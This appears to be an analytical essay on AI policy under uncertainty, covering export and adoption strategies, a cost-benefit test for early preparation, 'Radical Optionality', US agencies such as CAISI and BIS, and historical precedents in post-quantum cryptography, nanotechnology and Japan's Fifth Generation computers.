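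The value of a short lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress slows, the follower soon has an AI model that is nearly as good. If progress accelerates by itself and copying is slow, a three-month lead could come to mean a large difference in ability, as it does late in the model above. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman use both unknowns, the pace of progress and the ease of copying, to sort possible futures for AI policy. A country that expects rapid self-improvement has a stronger reason to protect its models and less time to benefit from training more engineers.

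### Selling AI abroad and spreading it at home

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data centre services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can support the proposals it selects with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees. Agencies already had the power to offer most of this support, so the order did not need a new law.

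A month later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for using AI throughout the economy and public services. It sets a target "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't define the rate precisely, and officials under pressure to meet the targets may count software that people have installed but rarely use. The plan also gives little indication of how much more productive users will be.

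China's plan is closer to Ding's idea than the American programme is, because it focuses mainly on adoption at home rather than influence and sales abroad. Exports can pay for research and make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they don't help an American hospital or factory use AI well. Ding has argued in earlier work that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, so Beijing may be trying to fix a real weakness. The United States has no comparable national target for adoption, though its companies may not need one if AI saves them money.

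Chinese developers are also spreading their models abroad by giving them away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. By releasing the weights, it could let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gives up some revenue this way, but it needs far fewer chips to reach users around the world.

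Washington can cut off a service that runs on American computers, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Beijing has less leverage over users of Chinese open-weight models because it can't take back weights they have already downloaded, but this also makes those models a safer choice for a foreign government that fears being cut off.

Another problem for the American programme is that the Commerce Department both promotes and restricts AI exports. Indonesia and Brazil, for example, are potential customers for American AI packages, but the department's November 2026 licensing rule for chips applies to them. Buyers there might accept the licensing if approvals were quick and predictable. Otherwise, they can download a Chinese model that is about three months behind, though they will still need chips to run it, and the best ones are American.

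## Acting now or waiting for better information

In a few years it will be clearer how much a lead in AI is worth, but some policies will only work if governments start them before then. Collingridge (1980) called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

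Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but by then whole cities depended on cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology's effects become known so late. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects appear only after people have built products with it and used them widely. Waiting therefore produces the missing information only if someone is using the technology, and widespread use also makes the technology hard to change.

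*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the choice between acting early and waiting for better information is not a true dilemma. Knowledge and control both change by degrees, so there may be a period when officials know enough to act and can still do so easily. Collingridge wanted people to favour choices they could still correct after discovering a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasts. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

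### A test for preparing early

Suppose a government is worried about one dangerous capability, such as AI that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Preparing now is worth the money if:

**c < p × q × e × D**

- c is the cost of preparing now.
- p is the chance that the capability arrives within the planning period.
- q is the chance that, if it arrives, it does so before preparation begun later would be ready.
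- e is the share of the harm that preparation averts.
- D is the harm if nobody has prepared.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, a government could spend $0.7 billion over ten years on a team that tests AI models. There is a 30% chance that the capability arrives in that time and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives too soon for a team founded later to help. The team would avert 10% of a $100 billion harm, or $10 billion. The expected benefit of founding it now is $1.5 billion (30% × 50% × $10 billion), which exceeds the cost. It would still exceed the cost if the chance of the capability arriving were 15%, but not if it were 10%.

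The value of q depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning there is. If building a team takes three years and a clear warning comes four years ahead, q is zero and the government can safely wait, but if the warning comes only one year ahead, q is one. Replacing the world's encryption could take more than a decade, so governments have started before anyone has a quantum computer that can break it.

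The test slightly understates the case for early preparation, because a government that waits may have to pay for the team later anyway. But it also favors early preparation by assuming that a later team would be no better. If waiting taught officials enough to build a team that averted 20% of the harm, that team would avert as much on average as the early one, because it would be ready half the time. Waiting would then be the better choice, since the government would save its money if no warning ever came. This argument for waiting is weaker if the early team can also learn and change its tests as it works.

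### The cost of a bad rule

A law is harder to change than a test. Suppose the government instead restricts certain AI models by law, at a cost of $0.5 billion, and averts the same share of the harm. The law has a 10% chance of turning out badly, for example by holding up medical research while missing the dangerous models. If it has no expiry date, a bad law does $20 billion of damage before Congress repeals it. If it expires after three years unless Congress renews it, the damage is $5 billion.

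| Measure | Direct cost ($ billion) | Expected damage from a bad rule | Total cost | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Permanent law | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Law that expires | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The permanent law fails the test because the rule might turn out badly. Without that risk it would pass easily, and it would still pass if the risk were below 5%. The expiring law passes, provided that Congress would renew it if it worked.

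A law meant to guard against a dangerous capability helps only if that capability arrives, but a bad law does harm either way. Uncertainty about a technology therefore weakens the case for a permanent rule, because it makes the rule less likely to help and harder to write well. However, waiting can also have irreversible consequences, for example if a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model in the meantime.

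### "Radical Optionality"

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, while spending whatever it takes to be able to regulate it well later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base this strategy on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
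- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

In an undated preview, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version drops this assumption but still argues that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

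In terms of the test, the first assumption means that p is not tiny, the second that an early rule could easily be a bad one, and the fourth that q is high. There is some evidence for the fourth. The US government's testing centre and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 but released their first benchmark only in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. The models Scale tested answered most of these questions, even when they recognised the possible danger.

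Winter and Bullock disagree with libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who recommend leaving AI to the market. They agree that governments overregulated nuclear power, but point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have comparable military uses, governments will eventually step in, and those that are unprepared are likely to do it badly. The comparison is weak in one respect, because regulators can tell a bomb from a power station, but the same AI model can help a defender fix a software flaw and an attacker exploit it.

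Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution, which would require developers to prove a system safe before building it. Some scholars defend this approach where the possible harm is effectively infinite, such as human extinction. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it.

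Their other objection is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can start to miss important models.

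### What the measures would cost companies

Winter and Bullock say that, with some exceptions, their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The table covers the main measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Possible cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sending safety test results and security details to a federal agency | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Whistleblower protection | Banning retaliation against employees who tell the government about serious dangers | Some lawsuits and lost trade secrets |
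| Updatable definitions | Letting an agency revise which models a law covers | Less certainty about future rules |
| Testing capacity | Hiring government testers and supporting independent ones | Staff time and possible delays |
| Security of model weights | Setting voluntary standards, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts | Better security, which could be expensive |

The claim is most convincing for reporting. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Producing the information in each email would take much longer than sending it, but leading companies already test their models. None of the leading companies that commented on the rule objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes.

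Whistleblower protection also seems to impose little burden, and it would fill a gap. California's law on frontier AI protects only employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risks. Federal protection could cover anyone who reported a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law.

The best Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones, so a 30-day wait for government testers could use up a third of an American company's lead. The delay would be shorter if the government tested a model while the company was finishing its own checks.

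Security is the hardest measure to reconcile with the claim. Protecting a model from a determined foreign intelligence service might require isolated computers and much stricter limits on which employees can use them, which would slow research. A company can avoid these burdens by ignoring a voluntary standard, but then the standard doesn't protect its models.

Winter and Bullock are much less worried about public money. They argue that even a policy with a 95% chance of being wasted would justify its cost "a thousand times over". For a $1 billion programme, that means an expected return of $1 trillion, so with a 5% chance of success, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. Transformative AI might involve sums that large, but a single programme would have to make an enormous difference to the outcome. Governments also have limited expert staff and political attention, however much money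 they are willing to spend.

### Would governments misuse the capacity?

Critics might object that officials with the power to regulate AI will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and finding they "hallucinate nails". They reply that collecting information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. In a July article, Bullock (2026) acknowledges that he can't rule out abuse, but argues that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action.

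BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, also investigates whether imports threaten national security. These investigations can lead to tariffs, as they did for steel and aluminium in President Trump's first term. BIS has since opened more than a dozen others, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that it was using the power "more aggressively than ever". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for another $20 million for this work. In this case, however, the request for more capacity followed the President's tariff policy.

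The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also casts doubt on the objection. The government's limited capacity to judge frontier AI did not stop officials from taking drastic action. But the shutdown also weakens Winter and Bullock's reply, because White House supervision offers little protection when the pressure to act comes from the White House.

Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Their strategy would help a government discover that a model is dangerous, but officials might still have only blunt or legally doubtful ways to stop its release.

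### American capacity in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing centre. This autumn the administration, which uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI, renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table compares CAISI with BIS and the UK's AISI.

| | BIS | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $235 million | About $15 million | Roughly $80–100 million |
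| Staff | 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Main duties | License exports, enforce controls, investigate imports | Test models, develop standards | Test models, advise other agencies |
| Legal power over companies | Yes | No | No |

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and its funding roughly doubled. Much of the new money went to export controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had last planned staffing for the whole bureau in 2016, six years before the main chip controls began.

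BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, almost double its current budget, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Kessler said his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle, and he wants to increase their positions from 299 to 669. The request includes only 38 more engineers and technical experts to help with licensing decisions, about one for every ten new enforcement positions. A bipartisan Senate bill would provide outside expertise through technical advisory committees, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026).

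BIS has also been slow. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, complained in a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that BIS had added no companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers since October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and slower reviews can be more careful. Kessler told Congress that his predecessors had been "rubber-stamping" licences, and that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

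CAISI is much smaller. It received $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of CAISI's parent agency has filled in since. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*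 (2026).

Sources put AISI's budget at almost six, eight or ten times CAISI's. The ratios differ because some count CAISI's loan and others don't, but all are consistent with a British budget of $80–100 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That comparison is misleading, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

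### Too little power or too little expertise?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department was able to take two models offline within hours, even if its legal argument was doubtful. The government also had some expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown. But those tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources.

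The government was poorly prepared in other ways. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the federal cybersecurity agency that protects critical infrastructure still couldn't use the model weeks later. Senator Budd's office (2026) noted in a letter that President Trump's order of 2 June gave tasks to that agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing.

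Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has close links to the Prime Minister's office and the intelligence services. In their reports on their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI's lack of legal power therefore can't fully explain its weak position. Money, staff and access to senior officials probably matter more.

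Some of the trouble at BIS seems to come from its leaders' decisions. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department faced scrutiny in November for letting Chinese companies handle Nvidia chips despite warnings from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Former officials also alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If they are right, more investigators would produce more evidence, but the department might not act on it.

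Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would cost about $0.7 billion over ten years, the same as the testing team in the example. That team passed the test on the assumption that it would avert 10% of the harm. If officials acted on its findings only a quarter of the time, it would avert 2.5%, its expected benefit would fall below $0.4 billion, and the team would fail the test.

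## Past preparation for capabilities that did not yet exist

Governments have prepared for speculative capabilities before. In 2016 the United States began looking for new encryption that could withstand a quantum computer powerful enough to break existing encryption, which nobody has built yet. In 2000 it launched a nanotechnology programme amid excitement about machines that could build things atom by atom, though the programme mostly paid for other research. In 1982 Japan set out to build computers that could reason.

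### Why a quantum computer would break common encryption

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over the internet. In RSA, a widely used version, the recipient multiplies two primes, publishes the very large result and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. For the common 617-digit size (2,048 bits), finding them with the best method for ordinary computers would take about 2^112 operations (more than 10^33), according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026).

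In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method of factoring numbers, for use on quantum computers, which relies on a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order. Halfway through the pattern the remainder is 4, and the numbers just below and above it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. When the number to be factored is larger, the two numbers found this way usually share a factor with it, which is then easy to extract. Some starting numbers fail, but a few tries are normally enough. For a 617-digit number the pattern is so long that no ordinary computer could find where it repeats, but a large quantum computer could.

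Elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys, depends on a related problem that Shor's method also solves. Longer keys would not protect either system. Symmetric encryption, where both sides already share a key, is much less vulnerable, and doubling the key length protects it against known quantum attacks. The solution is therefore to replace the public-key part with algorithms that use different mathematics and run on ordinary computers.

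### Stealing data now and reading it later

A spy can record encrypted traffic today, store it and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, cites this risk as a reason to act.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, gave a simple test of whether an organisation is already late. It is late if:

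**x + y > z**

- x is the number of years its data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption.
- z is the number of years until someone has the machine.

Suppose an organisation's files must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing its encryption takes 8 years (y), and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years (z). A file sent just before the replacement is finished in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, so it is exposed for its last six years. Other files sent between year 2 and year 8 are exposed for shorter periods. Files sent before year 2 are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. To avoid all exposure, the organisation would have had to start replacing its encryption six years ago.

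Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are less urgent. A forger needs the machine when forging the signature, so x is usually close to zero, and the same organisation could wait four years before starting. Equipment that will still check old signatures decades from now is an exception.

### The contest for new standards

Preparation for quantum computers that could break current encryption began when their arrival date was even less certain than it is now. The National Security Agency (NSA) announced in August 2015 that it was planning a move to quantum-resistant encryption. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) dropped his earlier estimate that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away and deferred to the agency. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) put the chance of someone breaking 2,048-bit RSA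 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031.

In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements for the public-key cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. NIST already set security standards for federal computers, so it did not need a new law. It accepted 69 proposals for the first round, published them and let outsiders attack them. In 2022 researchers using ordinary computers broke two prominent candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, after both had survived years of scrutiny.

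NIST (2024) announced the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. In March 2025 NIST chose another system for setting up keys, HQC, which uses different mathematics from ML-KEM.

The early start probably mattered a great deal. NIST's contest took almost eight years, and the main federal deadline for new key systems is six years after the first standards. If NIST had waited until 2025 and worked at the same pace, it would have had standards in about 2033, and agencies would have switched in about 2039. Rushing the contest might have saved several years, but NIST might then have chosen SIKE, a candidate later found to be insecure.

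### How far away is the machine?

Experts' estimates of how large a quantum computer they need have fallen quickly. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the quantum version of bits. Qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. Żarski and colleagues collect several estimates of how many physical qubits are needed in total. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives figures for machines that use single atoms as qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives figures for circuits that make one type of error very rare.

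| Estimate | Target | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | RSA | Atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | RSA | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve | Atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |

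The fall in estimates from 20 million qubits to under a million is the most informative comparison, because both estimates are for similar hardware. The smallest estimates depend on hardware that engineers understand less well. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls a superconducting machine with half a million qubits probably more feasible than a rival design that needs fewer than 100,000. Existing machines have from hundreds to a few thousand qubits, and none can run the long, error-free calculation that Shor's algorithm requires.

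Experts have shortened their forecasts too. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put their average estimate of the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 19% to 34%, depending on how their answers are read. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by the same authors, put it at 28% to 49%, and the chance within 15 years at 51% to 70%. The chance within the 12 years in the example above is therefore close to even. But only 26 experts answered the 2025 survey, and people who work on quantum computing may be optimistic about their own field.

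*Quantum Horizon* (2026) combines surveys with hardware trends into a forecast with two peaks, so a planner should not simply use the average date as z.

### Deadlines and progress

The June 2026 order requires the federal government's most valuable and sensitive systems, apart from national security systems, to use quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. It also starts the process of requiring federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but MeriTalk reports that the budget office's guidance still has phases that run to 2035.

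The NSA requires new purchases for national security systems to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2030, which in NIST's terms means that people may still use them but must accept some risk.

The migration has gone fastest in key exchange, which is the easiest part to change. Major software libraries already support the new key systems, and the internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that they protected more than half of the human web traffic it handled. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can switch key exchange now with little difficulty, but that signatures and devices with slow connections remain a problem.

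Government systems are harder to assess. Agencies had to give the White House their first inventories by May 2023, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), issued in June, gave them 120 days to submit migration plans. Neither requirement shows how many systems have switched. In December 2026 the NSA was still telling operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, which is an early step. The Stack reported that Congress's audit office had complained that the country lacked a coordinated strategy.

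Money may also be a problem. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated a cost of $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, much of it to replace equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. Federal News Network's *White House to require post-quantum encryption plans from agencies* notes that this excludes classified defence and intelligence systems. The estimate also predates the earlier deadlines, and the June order depends on Congress providing the money.

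The mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography could also fail. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory weakens the mathematical problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the algorithm is far slower against the versions in use than known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to matter. A panel of cryptographers calculated that the new attack would need at least 10³⁰¹ operations, but said it was reasonable to expect improvements.

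This result is a good reason to have HQC as a backup and to build systems whose owners can replace the encryption again without rebuilding everything else. It is not a reason to abandon the standards. Delaying the switch would leave data under RSA, which a large quantum computer would certainly break.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed *assemblers*, machines much smaller than a cell that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place to form chemical bonds. They could build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected them to bring very cheap goods, new medicine and new weapons, and he warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he supported the idea with detailed calculations, and he later proposed small factories that would not need free-roaming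 machines that copy themselves.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around them all. The fingers would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay attached.

Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. Cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by bringing the right parts together. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry could work without water. His argument was stronger against one way of building an assembler than against all possible ways. Drexler could show that his machines broke no known physical law, but he had no tested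 way to make the first one.

Meanwhile, President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He described possible results such as materials ten times as strong as steel and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size, neither of which requires Drexler's self-copying assemblers. The programme defined nanotechnology mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so it covered much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics. Federal agencies were already spending about $270 million a year on such work. Their reviewers tended to favour projects that could produce results within the term of a normal grant, and the programme's supporters were reluctant to defend self-copying machines to a nervous public.

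Congress gave the programme a permanent legal basis in 2003. The House bill provided for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's goal. The final Act replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", the chemists' term for molecules arranging themselves without a machine to place them.

The National Research Council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of manufacturing systems like Drexler's, or the best research path to them. It neither endorsed the idea nor ruled it out, and recommended funding experiments that could connect the theoretical models to laboratory work.

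Leaving assemblers out of the main programme was probably right. The programme has cost more than $40 billion since 2001, and spending most of that on assemblers would have meant giving up useful research for a goal with no agreed first step. Nobody has built anything close to an assembler, but this is weak evidence that one is impossible, since hardly anyone funded attempts.

Leaving even small experiments out of the American programme looks more like a mistake. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to test proposals for building structures by positioning atoms mechanically. His group learned to switch pairs of atoms on a silicon surface using force alone, but did not build the diamond structures that Drexler's supporters hoped for. The American programme could have funded ten projects of that size for well under 1% of what it spent, and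 officials would have had better evidence than a debate between two experts.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. The first four generations of computers had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. MITI set up a central laboratory, borrowed researchers from eight electronics companies and spent about 54 billion yen (around $400 million) over ten years.

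The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Its engineers designed special machines with many processors to draw these conclusions quickly. One prototype had 512 processors, and the machines roughly reached the lower end of the project's speed target. But ordinary computers had improved so fast that few customers wanted special ones. Faster reasoning also did not give a computer the knowledge to understand a conversation. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

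MITI was right that AI would become important, but it chose the wrong method. The systems that eventually learned to converse were built on neural networks, which learn from examples. The project's supporters could fairly point to the researchers it trained, but MITI had promised much more.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a much larger effect on American policy than on the computer market. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and the hardware to run it. American companies set up a joint research corporation, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such cooperation. Britain began its own £350 million programme.

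DARPA staff had wanted a large computing programme before they heard of Japan's plans, so the threat may have done more to persuade Congress than to inspire the research. The American initiative did not produce general machine intelligence either, but it supported parallel computers and early self-driving vehicles. Because DARPA funded several approaches, some of its work stayed useful after expert systems, then the fashionable form of AI, disappointed their users. Japan's plans never produced a lead, but they gave its rivals a reason to spend more than twice as much as Japan did.

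### What made the quantum case easier

| | Quantum code-breaking | Nanotechnology | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen capability | A machine that breaks known kinds of encryption | Machines that build things atom by atom | Computers that reason and understand language |
| Powers used | NIST's standards role, then presidential orders | Research funding, with a law from 2003 | A ministry's research budget |
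| Public cost | $7.1 billion estimated for 2025–2035, excluding classified systems | Over $40 billion since 2001 | About $400 million |
| Result by late 2026 | Standards finished, migration under way, no machine yet | Useful materials, no assembler | Prototypes with few users |

Quantum code-breaking is an unusually specific threat. Officials know from Shor's algorithm which kinds of encryption a large enough quantum computer would break, so they can list the systems that use them and check whether each has switched to another kind. A government worried about molecular assemblers in 2000 could not have made such a list, because nobody knew what the first assembler would be able to do.

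The defence also works whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2050, so officials need only a rough date, to decide how fast to move. If the machine never comes, much of the money will have bought protection nobody needed. Organisations can limit the risk of switching by combining an old and a new key system, so that an attacker has to break both. Japan had no comparable way to make its special computers useful if its chosen method failed.

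NIST also had experience from running an open contest between 1997 and 2001 to choose a symmetric encryption standard. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened another NIST standard, so letting outsiders examine the new candidates helped to restore trust. The work has continued through four administrations, from Obama's to Trump's second, and President Trump brought the main deadlines forward instead of cancelling the programme.

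But the quantum programme offers little evidence about how to gain an advantage over a rival. NIST publishes its standards for everyone, and the June order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt them. President Trump signed a second order the same day to promote American quantum computing (summarised in Willrich 2026), which is closer to an attempt to gain a lead but is much too recent to judge.

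These three cases also cannot show how often early preparation succeeds, because they are so few and were chosen for being famous and well documented rather than at random. Even the quantum case could still turn out badly. A country might finish migrating on time and then learn that a rival had been reading its old messages for years.

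## Speculative capabilities or current institutions: the arguments

Officials who prepared for quantum code-breaking knew which systems to replace. Forecasts about AI seldom point to such a clear task, and people disagree about how much governments should plan around them. Some want governments to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet, while others want them to improve existing institutions and deal with the harms that technology already causes.

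### The case for planning around future capabilities

The case for planning ahead has four premises:

- The stakes are large. A technology that changed the economy or the military balance as much as industrialisation did would matter more than almost anything else a government deals with.
- Preparation takes a long time. A government that waits for proof may not have the staff, standards or laws ready when it needs them.
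- Early choices can be cheap. It costs little to hire a testing team or write a flexible definition before companies have built their products around the existing rules.
- Few others prepare. Voters and customers complain about faults they experience, and nobody experiences a capability that doesn't exist yet.

The last premise matters because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. If each doubling of the number of teams adds the same benefit, adding a second team to a field with one helps as much as adding 50 teams to a field with 50.

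All four premises have to be true of the same measure, and often they aren't. For example, a testing team is cheap, but a ban on exports to a large market is expensive even if the stakes are high. The claim that the problem is neglected is also weaker for AI than it was ten years ago, because several governments and the leading companies now test for dangerous capabilities.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article written in response, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. That is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't show which government measure would reduce it.

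### The case for current institutions

Critics first argue that forecasts are unreliable. A capability that a government plans for may arrive late, in a different form or not at all, as happened with Japan's Fifth Generation computers. Present harms are easier to identify. American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A regulator can measure such a failure and require someone to fix it.

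Attention is limited too. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with shrinking resources should deal with more urgent harms first. The German computer scientist Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that he worried far more about problems with existing AI, such as discrimination.

Another argument is that competent agencies with good engineers are useful whether AI progress accelerates or stalls. This is true, but people who expect transformative AI soon also want those engineers in government, so the argument doesn't favor either side.

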